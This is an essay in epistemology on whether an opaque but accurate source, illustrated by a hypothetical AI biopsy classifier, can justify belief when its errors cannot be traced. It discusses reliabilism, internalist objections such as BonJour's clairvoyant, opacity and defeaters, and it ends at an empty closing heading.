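# Whether a reliable track record is enough to trust a source that cannot trace its errors

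## What the question asks: reliable sources, opaque sources and traceable errors

People take many of their beliefs from sources whose workings they cannot follow. A source here is anything whose outputs people form beliefs from, such as a thermometer, a medical specialist or an AI system. In epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right, even if nobody can explain how the process works. Their critics reply that a success rate is little help once somebody disagrees with the source, because it does not show where a mistake might lie or how to correct it. The dispute is decades older than today's AI systems, many of which are accurate and very hard to understand.

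In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI system to classify biopsies, which are small samples of a patient's tissue. The system takes in a scanned slide and outputs only one word, "malignant" or "benign". It was right on 950 of 1,000 earlier biopsies whose true diagnosis later became known. A pathologist at the hospital was right on 800 of 1,000 comparable biopsies, but nobody has compared the two on the same slides. The system now classifies a new slide as malignant. The pathologist judges the tissue benign and can point to the features that persuaded her. Nobody, including the engineers who built the system, can identify the features that led to its output. An oncologist has to decide what to believe about this patient, and then whether to operate.

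Simple arithmetic on the two success rates, 95 percent and 80 percent, favours the machine, given assumptions that need a closer look. But the pathologist will sometimes be right when the system is wrong. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz says in Smithsonian Magazine that even where AI outperforms radiologists, a radiologist will catch some of the 5 percent that the machine misses. A success rate alone does not show which of the machine's answers are wrong. In the same article Nina Kottler, a chief medical AI officer, asks how anyone can make sure that the radiologist accepts the AI's answer whenever it is right and dismisses it whenever it is wrong.

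### Reliability and justification

The figure of 950 out of 1,000 is a track record, a count of a source's right and wrong outputs on cases where the truth became known. Reliability is the source's tendency to be right over a stated range of cases, including cases nobody has tested. A track record is evidence of reliability, but it can mislead. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the track record stays at 950 out of 1,000, but the system's reliability on the new images could drop to almost any level. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes how machine learning developers estimate a model's "true risk", meaning how badly it will do in practice, from its "empirical risk", the error they measure on data whose answers they already have. The hospital's measured error rate of 50/1,000, or 5%, is an estimate of the true rate, which is unknown.

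In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the paper that launched the modern theory, Alvin Goldman allowed that a "tendency" could mean either the actual long-run frequency of true beliefs or a propensity, which also covers situations that never arise. He left the term vague because people ordinarily expect the frequency they observe to hold for both. The philosopher of technology Juan Durán, in *Beyond transparency* (2025), chooses propensity and argues that an algorithm's reliability is "not merely a matter of track record".

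The choice of range probably matters more for the oncologist, because she is asking about one slide and the 95% is a rate for a whole class of cases. That rate holds over a mixed run of biopsies, but it could be 60% for some rare kind of tumour. If the range includes only this one slide, the system is either always right or always wrong. Goldman noticed this difficulty for belief-forming processes in general.

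A justified belief is reasonable or well-founded but not necessarily true, so the oncologist can be justified and still be wrong. According to Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and nothing defeats it. The process need not be perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) notes that the theory is vague about what proportion of the beliefs a process produces must be true, though it must presumably be well above one half.

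This makes process reliabilism an externalist theory, because whether a belief is justified depends partly on facts outside the believer's perspective. Internalists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes their view that two people who are alike in their mental lives, or in what they can discover by reflection, are justified in believing the same things. Imagine two oncologists in different hospitals who have read the same test report, see the same word on the same kind of screen, and think the same thoughts about it. One hospital's system is reliable, but the other's has developed an unnoticed fault and is now right about half the time. An internalist has to treat the two beliefs alike, while a process reliabilist counts only the belief of the oncologist with the reliable system as justified.

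Durán also contrasts "internal" with "external", but he means internal or external to the algorithm, whereas epistemologists mean internal or external to the believer's mind. Justifying a verdict by following it through the code is, in his terms, internal to the algorithm. His own theory, computational reliabilism, relies on several kinds of external evidence, such as validation tests and the scrutiny of scientists, and he calls each item of such evidence a reliability indicator. An oncologist who knows the results of a validation test has evidence that is external to the algorithm but internal to her own perspective, so accepting evidence of Durán's kind does not by itself make anyone an externalist about belief.

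The 95% figure describes the machine's reliability, but it is the oncologist who forms the belief. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that the process that produces a belief includes the person who reads the output. In their example, a robot's screen shows "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is a door beyond any reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one reader and an unreliable one for another.

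### Opacity

The pathologist errs four times as often as the system, but only the system gets from slide to verdict in a way nobody can follow. The standard definition of this opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Paul Humphreys, 2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given moment if the person does not then know at least one of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know all of them.

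Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time, so a process that is opaque to the oncologist may be clear to an engineer, or may become clear to the oncologist later. Essential opacity does not go away with study. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. A process counts as opaque to someone who is ignorant of just one relevant element of it. By that standard, the pathologist's judgement is opaque even to her, because she can name the features she saw but cannot describe how her own visual system works.

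A source can be opaque even when people can inspect all of its workings. The hospital's engineers may be able to open the file that holds the network, print every number in it, and log every multiplication it performed on the new slide, but there would be too much for anyone to go through. Quantity is only part of the problem. In *Opacity thought through*, Claus Beisbart (2021) imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. She may know that a variable was above 1 at some step and above 0.8 at the step before, without grasping that the earlier value is the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to work out what would have happened if a particular step had gone wrong. Because Susan can know every step and still lack understanding, Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know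 and understand why its outcomes arise.

Susan's trouble with "what if" matters for tracing errors. To find the step that made a diagnosis wrong, an engineer has to know which step would have changed the diagnosis if it had been done differently. A complete log of what happened does not contain that information.

Beisbart also complains that Humphreys never makes clear which elements of a computation are relevant. If they are large chunks, there are few enough for a scientist to know them all, but if they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart does not want to leave the choice to each person's interests, because that would make opacity arbitrary. But much of the arbitrariness disappears if the purpose is to find errors, since the relevant steps are then those that affect whether the output is right.

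Some of those steps took place long before the slide arrived. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) applies the idea to training, the process in which a network adjusts its internal numbers to fit examples. It observes that even designers with full access to the training may not understand how the network learns. A fault in the hospital's system could originate there. Opaque methods may still deserve trust. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) uses "black box" for a method whose inputs and outputs people can see without seeing why one leads to the other. It allows that people may establish trust in a method without understanding how it works.

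### Detecting, locating, explaining and correcting

"Finding the error" can mean several things. Suppose that the surgeons operate and the tissue turns out to be benign. The hospital has now detected that the output was wrong, and it needed no knowledge of the system to do so. Locating the fault is a different job. It might be a smudge on the slide, the scanner's colour settings, a batch of mislabelled training images, or something inside the network. Explaining it means saying why that fault led to this verdict: perhaps the scanner darkened the cell nuclei, and in the training images dark nuclei usually went with cancer. Correcting it means changing something so that the mistake does not recur. (Staff can also just replace the wrong diagnosis in the patient's file, which leaves the source exactly as it was.)

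People can have some of these abilities without the others. Engineers might swap the scanner, see the errors stop, and never learn why. They might retrain the network on more slides and lower the error rate without locating the fault, though they would then have little idea whether they had removed it or covered it with a new one. Or they might know that the mislabelled images caused the errors but have no way to undo their influence. Error tracing is the search for the step, input or assumption that produced a wrong output, in order to correct it. An audit trail, a stored record of a system's inputs, versions, actions and outputs, may help with the search but, for Susan's reason, may not be enough to complete it.

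In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) discusses failures in organisations that have built large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, into their procedures. He argues that investigators can work out how a model's output contributed to a failure and still not be sure which instructions or internal states caused that output. Aircraft carry recorders so that investigators can reason backwards from a crash, and investigators often reassemble the wreckage too. Schliesser finds no equivalent for language models and concludes that this makes it harder to learn from errors. How much harder is an empirical question. Engineers can at least run a model again on altered versions of the same input, which nobody can do with a crash.

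Traceability also differs from accuracy, since a number traced to a flawed experiment can be wrong and a number that nobody can trace may still be right. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, treats traceability as measurable claim by claim, by checking which run of an experiment produced a reported number. In a test sample, a cautious automatic checker could certify 23% of the claims, and more than 90% of its certifications were correct.

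### Error theories and defeaters

The oncologist can't tell from the 5% error rate which verdicts to doubt. For that she needs an error theory, an account of why and in which cases a source goes wrong. (This is unrelated to error theory in moral philosophy.) Suppose the system tends to mistake inflamed tissue for cancer because its training images contained little inflammation. If she knows this, she can check whether the slide shows inflammation.

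A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* separates two main kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, as when a second biopsy from the same spot comes back benign. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the grounds for the belief are a poor guide to the truth. In the encyclopedia's example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, then learns that red lights are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their look no longer supports the belief that they are. In the hospital, a technician's report that the scanner was out of calibration that morning would have the same effect.

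The pathologist's disagreement is dissent, meaning disagreement with a source's output by a person or another source with some claim to be heard. If she says only "benign", she offers a rebutting defeater, and its weight depends on how her success rate compares with the machine's. If she says "this tissue is inflamed, and the system gets inflamed tissue wrong", she offers an undercutting defeater. The oncologist can then check both claims, and the pathologist's 80% success rate matters much less. An error theory lets a dissenter make this second kind of objection. Where nobody has one, dissent tends to become a comparison of success rates, and the less accurate party starts at a disadvantage even when she is right.

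### Three questions and four positions

The question of whether a track record is enough combines three questions. If the oncologist defers to the system, believing "malignant" just because it is the system's output, is she justified before anyone has objected? Is she still justified once the pathologist disagrees? If the output is wrong, can anyone find and correct the error?

Questions about justification concern what a person may reasonably believe at a given moment, whereas whether anyone can find and correct an error depends on what people can do with the source, perhaps months later. Critics are right that a success rate does not show where an error lies, but this alone does not settle whether the oncologist's belief is justified. They need a further premise connecting traceability with justification, and much of the argument is over whether there is a good one. Reliabilists, for their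 part, could prove that her belief is justified without helping the hospital learn from its mistakes. Verification, which means checking a particular output without relying on trust in the source, does not help with this either. A second biopsy might establish what is wrong with the patient without correcting the fault in the system.

Four positions compete over these questions:

- Reliabilists, Goldman and Durán among them, hold that a belief is justified if its source is in fact reliable and nothing defeats the belief, however opaque the source may be.
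- Internalists hold that the believer also needs reasons of her own, available from where she stands, for trusting the source.
- Defenders of traceability hold that a source deserves trust only if somebody can find its errors and correct them.
- Others, in line with the argument of Inkeri Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, hold that trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do, so that the community around an opaque source has to answer for its errors.

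## The case that reliability is enough

Goldman wanted to explain the standards people already use for belief, not reform them, and to avoid terms such as "evidence" or "good reason", which would need explaining themselves. He began by finding counterexamples to older proposals. According to one proposal, a belief is justified if the believer is unable to doubt it. But during the Watergate affair, some Americans may have been so dazzled by the presidency that they could not doubt Nixon's word, and this did not make their trust reasonable. According to another, a belief is justified if holding it guarantees that it is true. Goldman imagines a man called Humperdink, whose fraudulent logic teacher has told him that any statement of the form "A or B or C...", with at least forty parts, is very probably true. Humperdink believes one such statement for this reason. Because one of its parts is "I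 exist", the statement must be true if he believes it, but he hasn't noticed this, and his belief is still unjustified.

The fault in these cases lies in how the person came to the belief, so Goldman turned to the causes of beliefs. People think poorly of beliefs that come from wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning or hasty generalisation, which often lead to error. They think well of beliefs that come from ordinary perception, memory, sound reasoning or introspection, which mostly lead to truth. Goldman proposed that this difference in reliability explains why people judge the beliefs differently.

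More reliable processes also produce better justified beliefs. Suppose Jones believes he has just seen a mountain goat. His belief is better justified if he had a good look from 30 yards than if he caught a glimpse from far away, and careful looks at close range are also right more often than distant glimpses. The same is true of vivid memories compared with hazy ones, and of conclusions from large, varied samples compared with conclusions from narrow ones. An internalist can answer that a close look gives Jones better evidence as well as a more reliable belief, so these cases do not settle which of the two matters. Settling that requires cases where people use a reliable process but can say nothing in its defence.

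People hold many beliefs without being able to explain how they formed them. Hardly anyone can describe how light on the retina becomes the belief that there is a goat on the hillside, and a four-year-old knows nothing about the process. Goldman thought that young children and animals have justified beliefs even though they have no views on where those beliefs come from. Adults are often in a similar position with memory. Someone who learned from a good source that Lincoln was born in 1809 may have forgotten the source long ago and be unable to defend the date. Goldman counts the belief as justified if the original evidence was good and memory has preserved the belief. If justification required people to explain the process, a large part of what everyone believes would be unjustified.

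The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes a further attraction of Goldman's theory: it lets the demand for reasons stop at perception. If every belief needs a reason, and every reason is another belief, that demand goes on forever or runs in a circle. Perception need not start from other beliefs, and it justifies the beliefs it produces just by being reliable. Reasoning and memory do start from other beliefs, so Goldman asks only that those beliefs be justified and that the processes be conditionally reliable, meaning that they mostly yield truths when they start from truths.

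Goldman added one restriction, which is that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led him to give the belief up. Suppose Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him that his memories of being seven are false, and he still believes the memories. They are genuine, so a reliable process produced his beliefs, yet it seems wrong to call those beliefs justified. Under the restriction they are not, because Jones could have thought through what his parents said and given them up. Goldman admitted that "available" is vague.

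Goldman worried more about a stranger case, a world where a kindly demon makes wishes come true. Wishful thinking would be reliable there, but few people want to call the beliefs it produces justified. Goldman tried several answers and ended by suggesting that people call beliefs justified when they come from processes they *believe* to be reliable. This probably does explain how people use the word, but it relies on a process's reputation, which can differ from its actual reliability.

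### From eyesight to computers

The theory does not carry over directly from an eye to a computer. Goldman counted only operations inside the believer's nervous system as belief-forming processes, though "with some hesitation". He also considered someone who believes whatever the Pope asserts. If the Pope were infallible, this habit would never fail, but Goldman thought the resulting beliefs would still not be justified. He suggested counting a process only if it can take in beliefs on any subject. That rule would also exclude the habit of believing whatever the biopsy system outputs. The oncologist might still be justified by some broader habit, such as relying on well-tested instruments, but then that habit's reliability would matter as well as the machine's 95%.

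Computational reliabilism puts the computer in place of the mental process. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust*. They hold that a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it, and that a simulation is reliable if its results are trustworthy most of the time. They name four sources of reliability. The first is verification and validation. Verification tests the program rather than a particular output, checking that it correctly solves the mathematical model, and validation checks that its results match the world. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models and see whether they all give the same result. The other two are the past successes and failures of similar methods, and the knowledge of experts.

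Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medicine. They imagine "dose-AI", an opaque system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. In their view, medical staff are justified in trusting a dose because dose-AI is reliable, and nobody has to see inside it. The usual remedy for opacity is a second program that displays which variables led to the dose. They think this leaves the same problem, because someone then has to show that the second program describes the first correctly, and the second may be just as opaque.

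This is a fair warning about coloured maps, but it is in tension with the rest of their theory. If tests and expert scrutiny can justify trust in an opaque dosing system, they should also be able to justify trust in an opaque system that produces explanations. The argument shows only that explanations need testing, and someone who favours transparency can agree with that.

Durán and Jongsma also separate believing from acting. An algorithm may reliably detect that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both groups would be putting safety first. Similarly, the oncologist could be justified in believing a "malignant" result and still have to work out with the patient whether to operate.

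### What makes an algorithm reliable

In his later chapter Durán extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the reliability indicators into three types.

Technical performance includes accuracy, error rates, and how people collected the data, built the program and maintain it. The standard example is validation, in which researchers compare the algorithm's prediction of how a disease will progress with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. These indicators can also reveal that a system is unreliable. The software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had tested it too little, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from doing harm.

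Scientific practice, the next type, concerns how far an algorithm draws on accepted theories and expert knowledge. BenevolentAI, a system for finding uses for drugs, used a structured map of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs to pick out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a second system, BenevolentAI*, that recommends a drug by finding patterns in data without any of this biology. He argues that researchers should believe its recommendation only after clinical trials and a comparison with what people know about the disease.

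The last type is social scrutiny, which Durán calls the "social construction of reliability". After the announcement about baricitinib, other scientists objected that the drug blocks signals that the body uses to fight viruses, so it might expose some patients to infections worse than COVID-19. The researchers who had used BenevolentAI largely accepted this and narrowed the conditions under which they relied on the system. The critics found the problem by reasoning from what they knew about the drug, and did not need to trace anything through the algorithm.

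Durán treats reliability as a propensity, so for him it was always more than a track record. The indicators also matter because good past results can be partly manufactured. Developers choose the data and adjust settings such as the number of layers in a network, and with enough adjustment they can often reach the score they want. A developer who reports 95% after trying hundreds of settings has weaker evidence than one who reports 95% from a single planned test, although the two records look identical. Knowing how the developers worked helps to tell them apart. (Durán has a separate reply to the worry that a high success rate can hide rare but serious errors.)

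### The network that sorted faces

Durán's main example is a network with excellent reported results. Wu and Zhang (2016) collected identity photographs of 1,856 men, 730 of them convicted criminals or wanted suspects, and trained a network to sort them into criminals and non-criminals. Durán gives its accuracy as 0.9540, or about 95%, but that number is the chance that the network gives a higher "criminal" score to a randomly chosen criminal than to a randomly chosen non-criminal. The network sorted 89.51% of the photographs correctly.

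As a check, Wu and Zhang also labelled the photographs "criminal" and "non-criminal" at random and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than chance. They reasoned that if the network had only been memorising photographs, it should have performed well with random labels too. The result suggests that the two real groups of photographs differed in some systematic way, but it can't show that the difference was in the faces.

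Durán denies that this network's output could justify anyone in believing that a man is a criminal, however accurate the network is. Accurate predictions can come from a mistaken picture of the world. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions and is not a trait of faces, and the network has no connection to criminology or anything else people know about crime. He also thinks transparency would not help. Wu and Zhang could point to the facial measurements that drove a verdict, such as the curve of the mouth, but the relevance of those features is itself in doubt.

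*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler explanation of what went wrong. The criminals' photographs came from the police and the others from the internet, so any consistent difference between the two sources would match the labels perfectly, and a network will use whatever difference it finds. In a similar study that reported 97% accuracy, every "criminal" image was a digitised print in one file format and every "non-criminal" image was a photograph of a live person in another, so that network may have learned to recognise a camera. Wu and Zhang say they took steps against differences in cameras and image compression. But they concede that they could not control for the men's social and economic status, and they expect that their network would have done worse if they had.

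Their own reply to critics is even more damaging. In it they calculated that a man whom the network flags has only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. They took 0.36% as the crime rate in China and assumed that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else. Among 100,000 men, it would then flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and about 6,975 of the 99,640 innocent men, so only 320 of the roughly 7,295 flagged men would be criminals.

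Someone who believed every "criminal" verdict about men in the street would thus be wrong about 96 times in 100. No reliabilist has to call those beliefs justified, and they are unjustified on Goldman's original theory without any appeal to social scrutiny or criminology. The example is good evidence that an impressive figure can mislead, but much weaker evidence for Durán's further claim that real reliability would not be enough either. Testing that claim requires imagining a network whose "criminal" verdicts turn out true 95% of the time, in every city, year after year, for reasons nobody understands. A plain reliabilist would have to accept that its users' beliefs are justified. Durán still denies this, so his theory is more demanding than the one it grew from.

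### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Medicine gives the plain reliabilist some support. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than fifty years without being sure why it does. Withholding either drug until someone could explain it would have been cruel. Medical theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. The reasoning was easy to follow, but clinical trials eventually showed it was wrong. Where knowledge of causes is this patchy, a well-tested result is often safer to rely on than a good explanation. A hospital that chooses a less accurate system because people can follow it may miss cancers that a more accurate but opaque one would have caught.

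The argument shows that people can reasonably rely on something without knowing how it works. But these drugs earned trust through testing on patients, ideally in trials that assign treatment at random, which is stronger evidence than a count of right answers on stored data. Durán discusses a network that predicted which pneumonia patients were in danger. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically correct because hospitals gave them more intensive care and they tended to survive. A doctor who used the score to decide who could go home would have sent away some of the people who most needed treatment. The network accurately predicted how patients fared with the care hospitals usually gave them, but the doctor needed to know how they would fare without it. A trial in which doctors acted on the scores could have exposed the danger, though it would have put patients at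 risk.

A drug's failure is also often easier to notice than a wrong diagnosis. If lithium does not help a patient, her doctor can usually see that her mood is no better and try something else. A false "benign" may go unnoticed until the cancer has spread, and a false "malignant" may lead to treatment that hides the mistake. So the comparison supports relying on opaque systems mainly where people will find out fairly soon if the output was wrong. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, reaches a similarly divided conclusion, finding a compelling case against letting black-box algorithms act on their own but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

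### Whether people are any clearer

A second supporting argument, made by Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, is that critics hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. A loan officer may decide within seconds because an applicant is well dressed, and then give respectable financial reasons for the decision. People are often mistaken about why they made a decision, and they are good at inventing reasons afterwards. The brain is also largely a black box. If the oncologist may trust a pathologist whose visual processing nobody can trace, rejecting a machine because nobody can trace its processing looks like prejudice.

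Zerilli and colleagues support some form of legal right to explanations. They oppose demanding a machine's inner workings when everyone accepts a few sentences from a person about what mattered most. But their case is mostly about reasons for action, such as why an official refused bail. The oncologist must first decide what to believe, and a short statement that can justify a decision to the person it affects may not be enough to show that a diagnosis is true.

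Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument after breaking it into two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to think they should be more transparent. The second premise looks doubtful even if the first is true. Engineers can redesign a network but not a pathologist's visual cortex, so it may be sensible to ask for more transparency from the machine simply because more is possible. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend higher standards of transparency for algorithms in certain kinds of situations.

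The best reply, however, is that people and machines fail differently. Everyone has long experience of human error. The oncologist knows that colleagues get tired, hurry, and dislike admitting mistakes, and hospitals have built their routines around this. A network might sort faces by file format, which no pathologist would do and nobody would think to check for. Copies of one network also share their faults, so a single flaw can produce the same wrong diagnosis in a hundred hospitals on the same day. Zerilli and colleagues cast doubt on whether a pathologist's reasons describe how she actually reached her diagnosis, but those reasons are still useful because others can check them against the slide. If she says that the cell nuclei look normal, a colleague can look at the nuclei.

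So human opacity is different in kind from the machine's and in some ways easier to accept. But the double-standard argument still weakens the critics' case somewhat, because they need to identify a fault other than opacity. If opacity alone removed justification, beliefs based on the pathologist's judgement would be unjustified too, and so would most of what people believe from what they see.

### Whether the indicators bring inspection back

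Several of computational reliabilism's indicators require looking inside the system, although the theory was meant to justify trust without doing so. Verification requires someone to examine whether the program carries out the mathematics correctly, whereas validation only requires comparing outputs with known answers. The indicators of scientific practice also require looking inside, because BenevolentAI and its imaginary twin differ in what they contain, and a researcher who could not find out what a system contains would not know which of the two she had. Durán and Jongsma argue that transparency cannot solve the problem of opacity, yet they add it to the list of indicators and call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. All of these checks involve inspecting the process, even though following every step that led to an output remains impossible.

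Durán and Formanek also bring back the demand for reasons. They accept that a researcher can know something just by relying on a reliable simulation, but if she thinks a particular method of verification is reliable, they require her to give reasons for thinking so. They add this requirement because Goldman's theory cannot explain why scientists test their methods at all. But the reasons will rest on further methods, which may also be opaque. This creates a regress that Goldman's theory avoided, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where it ends.

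Whether reliability is still what justifies the belief depends on what the indicators are for. If they are evidence, the system's actual reliability justifies the belief, and the indicators only help people find out about it, much as an eye test measures eyesight without improving it. But the indicators might instead be part of the justification itself. Durán leaves this open. He writes that indicators either have a "reliability-conferring property" or serve as means of conferring reliability, and he doesn't want to commit to a strong metaphysical view.

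Suppose that BenevolentAI and its twin would be right equally often over every range of cases that matters. If the indicators are only evidence, beliefs based on the two systems are equally justified, although it may be harder to know this about the twin. Durán puts the twin at a "justificatory disadvantage" because it lacks the biology. He could reply that a system without the biology would never in fact be as reliable. That may be true for drug discovery, but it is an empirical claim, and a few very accurate pattern-finders would refute it.

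The hospital's biopsy system is probably closer to the twin. It learned from labelled slides, and nobody can say whether what it learned has anything to do with pathology. Goldman's theory, if extended to machines, could justify the oncologist in trusting it on its reliability alone until someone objects. Durán's theory would require more than 950 right answers out of 1,000, and some of that further support could come only from people who had examined how the system was built and what it responds to.

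## The case that the believer needs reasons to trust the source

If a reliable process is enough to justify a belief, a person can have a justified belief without any idea where it came from or why it should be true. Laurence BonJour's *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) uses an invented man called Norman to argue that this cannot be right.

Norman is clairvoyant, and his strong hunches about distant matters are always correct. But he has never checked them, and he has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day he gets a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it. A reliable process produced the belief, so it is justified under the simplest form of reliabilism.

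BonJour thinks Norman's belief about where the president is would be unjustified whether or not Norman believes he is clairvoyant. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) sets out BonJour's reasoning. If Norman trusts the hunch because he believes he is clairvoyant, he is relying on a belief for which he has no grounds. If he has no view about clairvoyance, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he ought to dismiss the idea as a stray thought.

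*Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) summarises BonJour's later book, which presents three other clairvoyants before Norman. Samantha ignores evidence that the president is somewhere else. Casper has often tried to confirm his power and failed. Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that nobody has such a power. A reliabilist can call all three beliefs unjustified by also requiring that nothing defeats the belief. Norman is a harder case because BonJour gives him no evidence that could act as a defeater.

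Keith Lehrer, in *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), gives a case that is closer to an AI system. A surgeon secretly implants a thermometer and a small computer in Mr Truetemp's head, and the device makes him think of the correct temperature. In Beddor's version, he finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, believes it, and never checks. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature. Mattey (2002), in *Externalism and the Truth Connection*, explains that Lehrer distinguishes having correct information from knowing that it is correct. Truetemp has the information, but he has never assessed its source.

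BonJour also supposes that Norman believes, on ordinary evidence, that the attorney general is in Chicago, and has to bet on either this belief or his hunch about the president. BonJour says the rational bet is on the attorney general, even though the hunches are never wrong. A reliabilist can accept this and reply that betting is an action, whereas the theory is about belief. That reply is consistent, but it makes justification less useful to someone like the oncologist, who has to act on her beliefs and can't use reliability she doesn't know about.

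### Whether Norman really lacks evidence

Some reliabilists accept that Norman's belief is justified. Others question whether people have any general duty to examine the sources of their beliefs. Hauptli quotes the philosopher Robert Fogelin on the sense by which people feel the position of their limbs. Most people have never heard of this sense, yet nobody calls a man irresponsible for believing, with his eyes shut, that his legs are slightly apart. The comparison is not quite fair to BonJour, though, because people have been finding their legs where they expected them since infancy. They have this record even if they have never thought about it, and Norman has nothing like it.

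Goldman answered in 1986 that Norman can't be as short of evidence as BonJour says. A grown man with reliable clairvoyance would have noticed himself believing odd things that later checked out. Norman has noticed no such thing, so he ought to conclude that he isn't clairvoyant, and this conclusion defeats his belief about the president. Beddor finds the diagnosis plausible and extends it to Truetemp, who knows that ordinary people cannot feel the temperature to a fraction of a degree and has no reason to think he is different.

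To test the diagnosis, Beddor imagines Norman as a baby who sees his mother, hears the dog, and believes by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. He hasn't lived long enough for the lack of confirming evidence to count against his clairvoyance. Beddor is inclined to think that the baby's belief is justified. If so, the adult goes wrong by ignoring evidence against his hunch, and a person does not need positive reasons for trusting a source. But some philosophers still find the baby's clairvoyant belief worse than his visual ones, and intuitions about clairvoyant infants are weak support for a theory.

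The reply also depends on a good account of defeat, and Goldman's original condition about other available processes gives wrong answers. In one of Beddor's examples, Dina sees a red sculpture in a museum. A staff member tells her that it is white and lit by red lamps. Then the curator tells her that his colleague has confused it with another exhibit. Dina can now reasonably believe her eyes again. But under Goldman's condition her belief stays defeated, because believing the staff member is still a generally reliable process that is available to her and would change her mind.

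Beddor sketches two repairs without choosing between them. One works with degrees of belief, and the other starts from reasons and defines them through reliability. On the second, an experience gives a person a provisional reason for a belief if the person has a reliable process that would lead from the experience to the belief. Norman's hunch counts as such a reason, but his long experience of never seeing a sign of clairvoyance in himself or anyone else gives him a provisional reason to distrust it. A belief is justified only if the reasons behind it survive the person's other reasons. Norman's reason does not survive, but Dina's does, because the curator's statement removes the doubt that the member of staff raised.

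This concedes a good deal to BonJour, because the believer's other evidence now matters as well as the process that produced the belief. Beddor describes the resulting attitude to reliabilism as "cautious optimism". Two older problems remain. The first is how to decide which process produced a belief. The second concerns a woman whom a demon deceives about everything she sees. Her perception is wholly unreliable, but her experiences are just like other people's, and many philosophers feel that she believes as she should. For the same reason, it seems harsh to call the oncologist's belief unjustified when her system has developed an unnoticed fault.

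### What changes when the user knows the record

The oncologist with the working system also differs from Norman, because she knows the system's track record. According to Hauptli's notes, BonJour accepted that an outside observer who knew how reliable Norman was could use him as an instrument, much as people use a thermometer. Like that observer, the oncologist can reason that the system has usually been right about biopsies like this one, that its output is "malignant", and that the tissue is therefore probably malignant. None of these steps involves a claim about the inside of the network.

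So the objection to Norman's belief does not apply to hers. Norman and Truetemp lack evidence that their sources are reliable, but neither needs to know how his source works. If Truetemp compared his thoughts about the temperature with an outdoor thermometer on a hundred days and found them right every time, he would have a good reason to trust the next one, even if he never suspected that he had a device in his head. A known track record therefore gives him the kind of reason an internalist asks for. Anyone who thinks the source's errors must also be traceable needs another argument.

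The record also matters, in a different way, to a reliabilist who starts from reasons. Someone who had never heard of accurate diagnostic software might reasonably doubt that it was possible, just as Norman should doubt that he is clairvoyant. The record gives them a reason to set that doubt aside, as the curator does for Dina.

The original objection still applies to people who do not know the record. Beddor discusses a trainee doctor whose patient has symptoms that only one disease can cause. The trainee has not studied and does not know about the connection. The symptoms guarantee the disease, yet they give him no justification for diagnosing it. A visiting doctor who sees "malignant" on the hospital's screen and knows nothing about the system behind it is in much the same position. So are people who rely on a chatbot for legal or medical answers with no idea how often those answers are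 right.

For Lehrer, knowing the record may not be enough once somebody dissents. According to Mattey, Lehrer thinks justification requires people to understand how to meet objections to what they accept. The oncologist can cite the 95% figure to someone who says machines cannot recognise cancer, but she cannot use it to answer the pathologist's more specific objection about inflamed tissue.

### Checking a gauge against itself

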